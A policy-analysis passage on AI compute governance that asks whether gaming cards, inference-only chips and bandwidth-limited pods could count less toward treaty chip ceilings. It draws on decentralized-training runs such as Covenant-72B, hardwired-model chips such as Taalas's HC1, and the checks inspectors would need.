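A single gaming card is too slow to train a large model and has too little memory to hold one, so exempting gaming cards from a ceiling matters mainly if people can combine them. One buyer could gather thousands of cards in a data center, or thousands of owners could each lend a card over the internet. Training over the internet is much harder because a typical home connection sends data tens of thousands of times more slowly than NVLink, which connects Nvidia's data-center chips.

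### One buyer with thousands of cards

Gaming cards are a reasonable substitute for data-center chips when measured by arithmetic speed. Baker and colleagues equate 100 high-end gaming cards with 33 H100s, and IAPS similarly estimated that data-center GPUs would train large models about three times as fast as consumer cards in 2025. IAPS expects that, with enough engineering work, the cards would be slower mainly because of their lower rated speed and memory bandwidth. If that is right, a gaming card in a data center should count at roughly its full rated speed. IAPS thinks the gap could grow to about five times by 2035, because data-center chips are improving faster and manufacturers want businesses to buy the more expensive product.

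Memory is a more serious limitation. The data needed to train a 70-billion-parameter model would fill the memory of 14 H100s or 47 RTX 4090s, so engineers using 4090s have to split the model into more pieces, which then exchange data constantly. The RTX 4090 lacks NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between chips, so it has to send data through its PCIe slot at 32 GB/s at most, about a fourteenth of the H100's rate. The data also has to pass through the computer's main memory on the way.

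The cards also need more power. NVIDIA rates the RTX 4090 at 450 watts, so the three cards that replace one H100 use 1,350 watts, compared with 700 for the H100. A stockpile of 300,000 cards would draw 135 megawatts before cooling. That is far above 10 megawatts, the level at which the satellite program described in *How to Catch a GPU* found every site in its sample. NVIDIA's license terms add a legal obstacle, and buyers who ignore them can't count on support or warranty repairs.

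A much smaller collection of cards could still break a strict limit. Luo and colleagues got 192 trillion useful operations per second from each of 96 RTX 5090s. At that speed, 1,000 cards would take 60 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the size at which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty bans training runs. At their cost of $0.31 per card-hour, as Luo and colleagues report it, the run would cost about $450,000. They trained a small model, and each card would probably be slower in a larger cluster training a larger model. If the speed halved, the run would take four months.

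Many gaming cards are too thick to fit side by side in a server. The Chinese workshops that add memory to gaming cards also change some cards' shape and cooling, according to news reports cited by IAPS. Doubling an RTX 4090's memory to 48 GB wouldn't change its TPP, so the card would still count as 0.33 H100s by speed, but its weight by memory would rise from 0.3 to 0.6. A regulator who relied on NVIDIA's datasheet would miss the added memory.

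### How many cards there are

According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 4090 cards reportedly hoarded for sale to China*, NVIDIA doesn't publish sales for individual cards, but 0.62% of users in a late-2023 survey by the gaming platform Steam had an RTX 4090. If the same share of the 100 million GeForce users that NVIDIA reported in 2025 had one, there would be 620,000 cards, or about 207,000 H100-equivalents. The true number is probably higher now, because NVIDIA kept selling the card after the survey and then released the RTX 5090.

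On this estimate, a buyer who wanted 300,000 RTX 4090s would have needed nearly half of all those in use. That supports Aarne and Petrie's expectation that governments would notice a large stockpile, at least if the buyer built it quickly. IAPS's simulations, however, spread the buying over ten years and several generations of cards.

Ordinary gaming cards are much slower but far more numerous. If the average GeForce card had a twentieth of an H100's speed, 100 million of them would equal 5 million H100s. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the world's stock of AI chips from NVIDIA, Google and Amazon at 15.7 million H100-equivalents. Gaming cards might therefore have added about a third to that total at the end of 2025, but no one could gather more than a small part of them in one place.

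How many cards a country would buy also depends on its alternatives. IAPS thinks Chinese buyers would have little long-term reason to use gaming cards if China could make enough AI chips, since those chips will probably be about as fast as high-end gaming cards. A ceiling that exempted gaming cards would give buyers a reason to use them, because they wouldn't count toward China's allowance as Huawei chips of the same speed would.

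### How low-communication training works

In ordinary training, groups of chips average their gradients after every step, and home internet connections are too slow for this. Epoch AI calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 over connections with a typical upload speed of 60 Mbit/s would take 5,000 years, because it would require about 235,000 updates and each would take eight days to send.

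Low-communication training reduces the number of exchanges. In DiLoCo, a method that Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, each round has four stages:

1. Every group starts with an identical copy of the model and its own share of the training text.
2. Each group trains alone for a set number of steps, and the copies gradually drift apart.
3. Each group subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The difference records how its training changed the model.
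4. The groups exchange these differences and average them. Every group then applies the average to the starting model, so that all have identical copies again.

If θ stands for the starting parameters and θ₁ to θ_R for the parameters that R groups reach on their own, the update is:

new θ = θ − α × average of (θ − θ₁), …, (θ − θ_R)

The number α sets how far the model moves. When α is 1, the new model is simply the average of all the copies.

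Douillard and colleagues found that groups could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in quality, which cuts the data they need to send by a factor of 500. Quality falls because each group optimizes for its own text, and averaging the results doesn't quite match joint training. The loss grows with the number of groups, and going from one group to eight has the same effect as reducing the training compute by a factor of 1.5, according to Epoch AI. If every further eightfold increase multiplies the compute needed by another 1.5, a run with 10,000 groups would need about six times as much compute as a centralized one.

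Compression reduces the data further. In *Covenant-72B* (2026), Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues describe a run in which each group sent only the 64 largest values out of every 4,096 and rounded those to 2 bits each. Each group saved what it left out and added it to the next round's changes, so small changes were delayed but not lost. This cut each transmission for a model with 72 billion parameters from 288 GB to about 2 GB.

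### The largest runs over the internet

Covenant-72B was the largest training run of this kind when Lidin and colleagues published their report in March 2026. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and a blockchain system tested the contributions and rewarded the participants. At least 70 participants contributed at some point, with an average of 17 in each round. Each participant had at least eight of NVIDIA's B200s, a data-center chip newer than the H100. At six operations per parameter per token, the run took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly half of the draft treaty's limit.

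An earlier run, Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, also used data-center chips. The table compares the two with centralized runs. Marin 535B, an open project, was scheduled to finish its main training phase on December 1, 2026, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Huxiu's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026) gives its hardware and planned size. The figure for DeepSeek-V3 counts six operations per active parameter per token, so it is slightly lower than its engineers' estimate of 3.7 × 10²⁴.

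| Run | Location | Parameters | Training FLOP | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 112 H100s |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Up to about 160 B200s |
| Marin 535B | Centralized | 535 billion (23 billion active) | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 792 GPUs in 11 GB200 systems |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Centralized | 671 billion (37 billion active) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2,048 H800s |

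In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computing used for frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. It also found that the computing used in frontier runs had been growing about fivefold a year. If that growth continued through 2026, the largest runs at the end of the year would use several thousand times as much computing as Covenant-72B did.

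Communication took less time in the newer run, Covenant-72B, than in INTELLECT-1. INTELLECT-1's groups trained for about 38 minutes and then exchanged data for about eight, so they spent 82% of their time computing. For Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues report 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of exchange, which puts computing at 94.5% of the time. During the training periods, each B200 did about 530 trillion useful operations per second, slightly more than each of the newer B300s did in the Beam run.

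The 70 seconds is hard to reconcile with the report's connection speeds of at most 500 Mbit/s for downloads and 110 Mbit/s for uploads. In a full round, each group had to download about 2 GB from each of 19 others. At 500 Mbit/s, that would take ten minutes, and the group would spend less than two-thirds of its time computing. Perhaps the limits applied to each of a group's eight GPUs separately. Either way, ordinary home connections would have been slower.

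The finished model was about as good as centralized models of its size from several years earlier. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B from 2023, which had trained on nearly twice as much text. LLaMA-2-70B did better on some other tests, and the two models learned from different data, so we can't tell from the scores exactly how much training over the internet lowered quality. Another internet project had a much worse result. A version of its 40-billion-parameter model, Consilience, scored 24.2% on MMLU, about the same as the 25% expected from guessing.

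These results provide little evidence about gaming cards. Every participant in Covenant-72B had to hold the whole model and the data for training it, which would take about 48 RTX 4090s. Each used eight B200s, which together have the arithmetic speed of about 18 H100s, so the draft treaty's rule for clusters above 16 H100s would have covered every participant. Covenant-72B shows that scattered data-center chips can train a fairly large model together, but an exemption for gaming cards would not have excluded any of those chips from the count.

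### What home computers could contribute

A home computer usually has one good graphics card. At 16 bytes per parameter, an RTX 4090 can hold a model with only 1.5 billion parameters during training. The LLMQ software raises this to at least 7 billion by also using the computer's ordinary memory. DiLoCo would let thousands of owners train a model of that size together, but adding more owners would not allow a larger model, because each owner's computer must hold a full copy.

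To train a larger model, the owners would have to divide its layers among their computers. Each computer would process the text through its own layers and send the results to the next. Epoch AI explains that as models grow, computers spend a smaller share of their time waiting, because doubling a layer's width doubles the data to send but quadruples the arithmetic. Pluralis Research compresses the data up to 100-fold and has trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on a volunteer network. The model is about a tenth the size of Covenant-72B and far smaller than current frontier models.

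Reinforcement learning suits home computers better. Machines that only generate answers don't have to store or exchange gradients. They download the latest model and send back text, and the method still works if their copy is a few updates old. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 nodes this way to improve a 32-billion-parameter model, and the generating machines supplied four times as much computing as the ones that updated it. At 4 bits per parameter, a model of that size takes up 16 GB, which fits on an RTX 4090. A developer with a modest number of data-center chips could therefore use gaming cards for most of the computing in this phase, although someone would first have to train the original model.

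The number of participants matters as much as the method. Epoch AI uses Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, to gauge what might be possible. At the project's peak, its computers performed 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. A training network with the same useful speed could complete a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the scale of GPT-4, in 100 days. Bitcoin mining hardware suggests a higher limit. It is worth about $30 billion, and the same sum could build an AI data center capable of a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. But Bitcoin miners earn money, and an AI project would have to pay its participants comparably to attract as much investment.

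Training runs over the internet have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020. If that rate continued and frontier runs grew fivefold a year, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen before 2030, because the projects would struggle to attract enough hardware, but it thinks slow connections alone would not prevent a frontier-scale run.

### Frontier models and fixed limits

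Experts disagree about how far pooling consumer cards could go. Aarne and Petrie write that training models that are very powerful for their time across many home computers is "unlikely to ever be feasible". In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the researcher Ege Erdil considers it almost impossible to train a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers, because the internet is too slow and unreliable, but he thinks several small data centers might manage it. Epoch AI is more optimistic about the engineering, though it also expects projects that train over the internet to stay behind the frontier this decade.

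Scher and Thiergart worry more about how pooled cards would affect verification, partly because they have a different user in mind. Their main example is a government that splits a run among 20 data centers with 5,000 H100s each. They think a government determined to break a treaty could easily afford the extra 30% this would cost over a centralized run. Each site would use about 6 megawatts, which they consider too little to reveal the site reliably. About 15,000 RTX 4090s would match the speed of one such site. If consumer cards were exempt, the 4090s would also be legal to own, so inspectors who found them would still have to prove what the cards were being used for.

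*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) likewise separates large companies that link their own data centers from communities that train models over the internet. A community has to recruit strangers, which makes it harder to hide and supports Scher and Thiergart's expectation that large pools of consumer hardware would be discovered. An open project such as Covenant-72B is already public because it advertises for participants. Its participants also exchanged data through storage run by a single company, Cloudflare, so a government could have interrupted the run with an order to that company.

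These views can be reconciled because Aarne and Petrie are talking about the most powerful models of the day, and the evidence so far supports them. A volunteer network as fast as Folding@home could do a training run 20 times as large as the draft treaty allows and still be far behind the frontier. Such a run would defeat a ceiling meant to keep everyone below a fixed level, but it would hardly weaken one meant to restrain the leading developers.

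A ceiling on the leading developers could reasonably count a graphics card in a home for much less than one in a data center. If training across 10,000 separate participants takes six times as much computing as a centralized run, an RTX 4090 contributes about 0.06 of an H100 instead of 0.33. Even that overstates its contribution for large models, because it ignores the card's small memory. The reason for the lower weight disappears once a company moves the same cards into one building.

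### How long an exemption could last

Better algorithms gradually make small pools more useful. If the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the rate Scher and Thiergart cite, it drops to a ninth after two years and a twenty-seventh after three. Suppose a dangerous capability requires 10²⁵ FLOP today, and the largest pool likely to escape notice can manage 10²⁴. The pool will be large enough after log 10 ÷ log 3 years, or about 2.1. If the capability required 100 times what the pool could manage, the exemption would be safe for about 4.2 years, so a safety margin ten times as wide would last only about two years longer.

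Anyone who buys new hardware would reach the same capability sooner than owners of old cards, who benefit only from better algorithms. Scher and Thiergart also cite an estimate that computing per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year. Combined with algorithmic progress, this cuts the cost of a fixed capability by a factor of 3.9 each year, which shortens the periods to 1.7 and 3.4 years.

In 2026, the Marin team switched from a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, to a mixture-of-experts model. Hall (2026) reports in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that the new design was 6.7 times as efficient in theory but 3.6 times as fast in practice on Google's older TPU v4 chips. Neither number is an annual rate of efficiency gains for the whole field, because other developers were already using mixture-of-experts models.

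Gaming cards would probably benefit less than data-center chips from this progress in algorithms, because some of it relies on memory, which gaming cards have little of. The new Marin model has 129 billion parameters but uses only 16 billion per token. Training it at 16 bytes per parameter takes the memory of 86 RTX 4090s, compared with 11 for a dense model that does the same arithmetic per token. An estimate based on data-center training could therefore understate how long the exemption will last, at least until someone adapts the new methods to cards with less memory.

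Scher and Thiergart also warn that algorithms could improve faster than threefold a year once AI automates part of the research, as it has begun to do. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, a tenfold safety margin would last one year, which is less time than many treaties take to negotiate.

The trend is more favorable to exempting gaming cards if the ceiling is meant to restrain the leaders. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Unless gaming cards improve or sell at a similar pace, they will make up a shrinking share of the world's computing power. The exemption could therefore become safer each year if the ceiling rises with the frontier, but more dangerous if it is meant to enforce a fixed limit.

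## Whether hardware can be made unfit for training

Counting inference chips less heavily than training chips would be easier to defend if inference chips could not practically train a model, because a regulator would have less need to monitor how their owners used them. Engineers could design the chips without something that training needs. They could also use ordinary chips but slow the links between groups of them, so that the groups could answer users' questions but couldn't join a large training run.

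### What training needs and inference doesn't

Each layer of a model multiplies its input x by a matrix of parameters W. Most of the arithmetic in inference consists of such multiplications. Training does them too, and then needs three more calculations for each layer:

Gradient to pass to the previous layer: g × Wᵀ

Gradient for the parameters: xᵀ × g

New parameters: W − η × (xᵀ × g)

Here g is the gradient of the error with respect to the layer's output, ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns, and η is a small number that sets the size of the adjustment. Both gradients are matrix multiplications, so a chip that can multiply any two matrices quickly can do most of the computation in training. But inference never has to keep x for a backward pass and never changes W. A chip would be unfit for training if its circuits could run only the forward pass, or if nobody could rewrite its parameters.

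Most current inference chips have neither restriction. Scher and Thiergart list Groq's chips, Amazon's Inferentia and the transformer chip Sohu as hardware optimized for inference, and they cite a blog post about training on Inferentia. Some existing chips may be closer to unfit for training, because they perform operations in a fixed order that suits inference and lack the matching operations for the backward pass.

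Scher and Thiergart estimate that developing and testing a true inference-only chip would take at least two years and probably longer, although a table in the same report gives one to four years. Mass production would then take more time, and the chips would help only if they made up a substantial share of the hardware in use. They think it may be "extremely difficult or effectively impossible" to make a chip that a capable state could not use for training. Such a state could probably work around the missing operations, and researchers might develop training methods that suit the chips, as DeepSeek did for 8-bit arithmetic.

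They are more hopeful about domestic regulation. Companies are generally less capable than states and more likely to obey the law, and their employees may report violations. A government that limited each company's chips could therefore accept a weaker guarantee that hardware is unfit for training than the United States and China would want from each other.

### Programmable inference chips

OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom have since developed Jalapeño, which OpenAI describes as a "blank-slate design" for running language models. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that the chip isn't designed for training new models, and TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* calls it "inference only". But OpenAI wants it to run future models, so operators must be able to load new parameters and programs. TechInsights adds that programmers can assign work to individual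 parts of the chip and write code close to its basic instructions.

This means that "inference only" describes Jalapeño's intended use, and a regulator would need evidence about the chip's limits. None of this shows that Jalapeño could train a large model efficiently. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed as an unanswered question which specifications best indicate whether a chip suits training or inference.

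Jalapeño took nine months to get from initial design to tape-out, when a design goes to the factory, according to All About Circuits. OpenAI partly credits its own AI models. Designing an inference-only chip might therefore take less time than Scher and Thiergart expected, but production is slower. The Decoder reported plans for large-scale deployment in late 2026. In August, however, OpenAI expected only a limited number of systems that year, and SemiAnalysis wrote that it would be some time before the company had more than engineering samples. A chip meant to resist a government's efforts to train on it would also need much more testing.

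### Chips with a model built in

The Toronto startup Taalas builds chips that can't load a different model. It builds a model's parameters into the transistors, as SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) explains. The first chip, the HC1, runs only Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024. CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator delivers up to 17,000 tokens/s* (2026) also reports that the HC1 costs a twentieth as much to build as a chip from the AI chipmaker Cerebras and is about ten times as fast. According to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*, the HC1 has no high-bandwidth memory and no high-speed connections to other hardware.

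Running an 8-billion-parameter model at 17,000 tokens per second requires about 272 trillion operations per second. Because the HC1 uses 3-bit and 6-bit numbers, its TPP at that speed would be roughly 800 to 1,600, or 0.05 to 0.1 H100-equivalents. Counting the HC1 in full would use up a country's allowance on hardware that can't train a new model, so the case for exempting it is much stronger than the case for exempting the H20.

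The HC1 allows some fine-tuning through low-rank adapters. An adapter leaves the weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, A and B, so for input x the layer calculates xW + xAB. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, A is 4,096 by 16 and B is 16 by 4,096, the adapter has about 131,000 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in W. Adapters can change how a model behaves, which could matter if the ceiling exists to prevent misuse, but they are unlikely to turn an 8-billion-parameter model into a frontier one.

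*Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) proposes storing a model in the pattern of a chip's metal wires and predicts 5,555 times the throughput of an H100. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) proposes chips that each hold one model, like old game cartridges, and argues that programmability is essential for training but wasteful for inference. *CHIPSMORE* (2026) keeps the main model in memory that holds its contents without power, and adapters in ordinary rewritable memory that can serve as general storage when it holds no adapter.

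A regulator can't simply require a chip without rewritable memory, because running a model requires it too. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) points out that a chip with hardwired parameters must still move each conversation's cache, which changes with every token. All these designs are meant to be fast and use little power, and nobody appears to have published a test of how hard it would be for an owner to train on them.

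A built-in model also becomes outdated, and the owner has to buy new chips to replace it. This helps regulators because developers couldn't use the chips to generate samples for reinforcement learning on a new model, as they could with H20s. The chips can't receive the new model's updated parameters.

Chips with a built-in model, such as the HC1, could still produce ordinary training text. At top speed, 10,000 HC1s would generate about 14.7 trillion tokens in a day, roughly as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. Text from such a small model might not be very useful, but a stronger built-in model could make exempting these chips a serious gap in the limits.

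### How slow links separate training from inference

The other approach arranges ordinary chips in pods, with fast links inside each pod and a very slow link to everything outside. The slow link hinders training but not inference, because gradients are far larger than text. The 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples produces 140 GB of gradients per exchange. Over a link that carries 1 MB per second, one exchange would take 39 hours, and ordinary training needs one every few seconds. Identifying a token in a vocabulary of 128,000 takes 17 bits, so text at 1,000 tokens per second would need about 2 KB per second, or 0.2% of the link's capacity.

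Scher and Thiergart suggest a limit eight times as strict, of 1 megabit (125 KB) per second in each direction. At that speed, one exchange would take 13 days. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty treats separate machines as one cluster if the connection between them is faster than 25 Gbit/s, which is 25,000 times the limit Scher and Thiergart suggest.

The number is based on Llama 3.1 405B, a larger Meta model, and on pods of 128 H100s, the group size Meta used for most of that model's training. The table gives the calculated data rates for one pod.

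| Activity | Data into or out of the pod |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 131 GB/s |
| Training with rare, compressed exchanges | 13.1 MB/s |
| Proposed limit | 125 KB/s |
| Inference, reading prompts | 85 KB/s |
| Inference, writing answers | 17 KB/s |

The second row assumes that pods exchange data a hundredth as often and compress it a hundredfold. The proposed limit is about a hundredth of that rate, because Scher and Thiergart want a forbidden training run to take around 100 times as long as it would with fast links. They offer the figures as an illustration and say setting a real limit would require detailed work with AI developers.

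Such a slow link also hinders permitted work. Loading Llama 3.1 405B into a pod would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart propose a physical switch that occasionally permits fast transfers, for example once every 48 hours. Inspectors would have to supervise those periods closely.

Images and video are harder to accommodate. A pod that could serve text to hundreds of people takes eight seconds to send a 1 MB image. One option is to restrict most pods to text and monitor the others more closely.

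### Training that needs little communication

The proposed limit of 125 KB per second would still be effective against the training method used for Covenant-72B. In that run, each group trained for about 20 minutes and then sent about 2 GB. Under the limit, sending that much would take 4.4 hours, and receiving the same amount from each of 19 other groups would take three and a half days. The chips would therefore spend less than 1% of their time computing.

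The limit also remains effective when developers divide a model's layers among pods, a method that needs less communication than ordinary training. Scher and Thiergart calculate that a large model split this way would process 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 if developers compressed the data another hundredfold, compared with 2.6 million in Meta's training run.

Better methods could reduce this margin. If pods needed to exchange only a tenth as much data, the delay would also shrink to about a tenth. The regulator couldn't tighten the limit much in response, because reading prompts already uses two-thirds of it. Scher and Thiergart think compressing text could probably reduce a token from 17 bits to less than one, which would allow a limit more than ten times as strict. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, list the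 right pod size and bandwidth limit as open research questions. They expect training across separate sites to become a larger challenge.

Slow links restrict reinforcement learning less, because the pods that generate sample answers send out only text. A 70 GB copy of the updated model would take six and a half days to reach them, which would slow the work but not stop it.

Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that the limit might do little to slow training if generating data made up most of its cost. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* suggests that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for regulation. It also finds no comprehensive framework for governing the computing used for inference.

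### Pods large enough to train alone

A limit on external links doesn't stop a pod from training a model by itself. The pods of 128 H100s that Scher and Thiergart propose are eight times the size of the largest cluster the draft treaty leaves unmonitored. Pods are also becoming faster. NVIDIA's current racks link 72 Rubin GPUs, and SemiAnalysis reported in August 2026 that they were starting to ship. The table gives the time each group would need for a training run at half its peak 8-bit speed, with no outside connection.

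| Isolated group | H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 16 | 2 years | 20 years |
| 128 H100s | 128 | 91 days | 2.5 years |
| 72 Rubin GPUs | 637 | 18 days | 184 days |
| 128 Rubin GPUs | 1,133 | 10 days | 103 days |

If a rule allowed 128 chips per pod, a pod would therefore reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in three months with H100s, but in only ten days with Rubin GPUs. Two other proposals start their bans at 10²⁷ FLOP, which a pod of 128 Rubin GPUs would take about 28 years to reach.

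A regulator could avoid some of this by limiting a pod's total speed instead of its number of chips. A pod with the speed of 128 H100s could contain 14 Rubin GPUs, with a total of about 4,000 GB of memory. That is enough to run a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each, with plenty of memory left over for conversations. Such small pods would be less efficient, since Scher and Thiergart report significant gains from running inference on larger groups of chips. Pressure to allow bigger pods would grow as developers spread their models over more chips.

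A faster pod also sends out more text. In an earlier example, a server with eight H100s and a 70-billion-parameter model generated 4,800 tokens per second. Sixteen such servers would send out about 163 KB per second uncompressed, which is above the proposed limit. With the smaller caches that DeepSeek's technique allows, they would send out ten times as much. Regulators would have to require compression or set separate limits for different models and chips.

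### Limits in chips and limits in network equipment

*How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals for AI agreements, five of which include some restriction on bandwidth or delay. The restriction could be in the chips themselves or in the network around them.

O'Gara and colleagues describe two ways to build limits on connections between chips into the chips themselves. Under a "fixed set", a manufacturer authorizes each chip to communicate at high speed only with the other chips in its pod. Under an "adjustable cap", chips check each other's cryptographic identities before exchanging data, and only a regulator can change how many may connect. In both cases, the chips should stop working if they detect tampering.

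An adjustable cap would let a regulator relax the limit for an approved project, but attackers could target the mechanism for raising it, which would have to reject false instructions. A fixed set of chips is simpler but makes repairs harder. Chips in large clusters fail fairly often, and O'Gara and colleagues ask whether operators could replace them without creating a way to add unauthorized ones. They warn that compromising a few devices might undermine a limit on many chips.

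The H100 can already encrypt data it sends over PCIe. Chipmakers could extend this to NVLink, which would let a regulator control which chips can read each other's data. But such a limit would mostly apply to new chips, leaving the existing stock unrestricted for years.

Scher and Thiergart instead propose special network equipment for chips already in use. Inspectors would visit at random, watch the equipment through security cameras and monitor the supply of approved cables. They wouldn't need to see any code, model parameters or user data, which could make the arrangement easier for a government to accept. Scher and Thiergart think it could be ready in less than two years. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) estimates less than one year but says limits are more reliable when built into the chip.

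The equipment is easy to remove, however. This is useful if an agreement later permits large training runs, but it also lets a government abandon the agreement more easily. Scher and Thiergart say that limits meant to last for decades would have to be more permanent.

### What an inspector would have to confirm

The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook, a 2025 collection of US policy proposals, suggests a security certificate for exported AI chips, under which controls would become stricter only for less secure chips. Features that could help a chip qualify include fixed sets of chips and slow external links. A ceiling on chip stocks could use a similar certificate to count some chips at a lower weight, but the evidence would have to depend on the hardware.

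For a chip with a built-in model, an inspector would have to confirm that:

- the finished chips match the design that the regulator tested;
- nobody can rewrite the main parameters after manufacture;
- the rewritable memory is too small, or too restricted, to support training beyond small adapters;
- the built-in model is one that the agreement allows.

The inspector would also have to examine the rest of the system. AMD, which agreed to buy Taalas in August 2026, plans to develop systems that combine Taalas's technology with AMD's own GPUs. Those GPUs should count in full even if the Taalas chips beside them are not counted.

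Aarne and Petrie describe checks that could establish whether chips match their design, although they propose them for security processors. Independent laboratories would test every chip, and inspectors would examine a random sample, perhaps one in a thousand, in much greater detail. Some of those would undergo physical imaging. If inspectors examine a share p of the chips, their chance of selecting at least one of n altered chips is:

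1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If inspectors examine a random 0.1% of chips, their chance of finding at least one altered chip is about 10% when 100 have been altered, 63% when 1,000 have, and over 99.99% when 10,000 have. This suits a national ceiling, since a few hundred altered chips would add little to a country's total. It would be less adequate against a small group trying to reach a fixed dangerous capability. The calculation assumes that inspectors recognize an altered chip when they examine one.

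For ordinary chips in pods, an inspector would have to confirm the number and speed of the chips, account for every external connection, and measure how much data each connection can carry in both directions. Records would have to cover every repair and every use of the fast link. Since a pod could still train a model on its own, someone would also need to verify what it computes or keep the pod small enough that a forbidden training run would take years.

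If the limit really made a joint training run take 100 times as long, 128,000 H100s in separate pods would contribute only as much as 1,280 with normal links. A weight of 0.01 would reflect that contribution only while the limit stayed in place. A government that expelled the inspectors and replaced the network equipment would soon have all 128,000 chips available at full strength.

Network limits are a good reason to let a country use its chips for inference, but a poor reason to let it own more chips, because it could remove the limits later. Limits inside the chips could justify counting them for somewhat less if independent tests showed that the limits would take a long time to remove. The case for a weight near zero in a limit on training is strongest for chips with a model built into the hardware, because a country that left the treaty still couldn't rewrite the model's parameters.

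Any certificate would need regular review as training methods changed. Negotiators would have to agree in advance whether a country whose chips lost their certificate must give up some of them, and how quickly.
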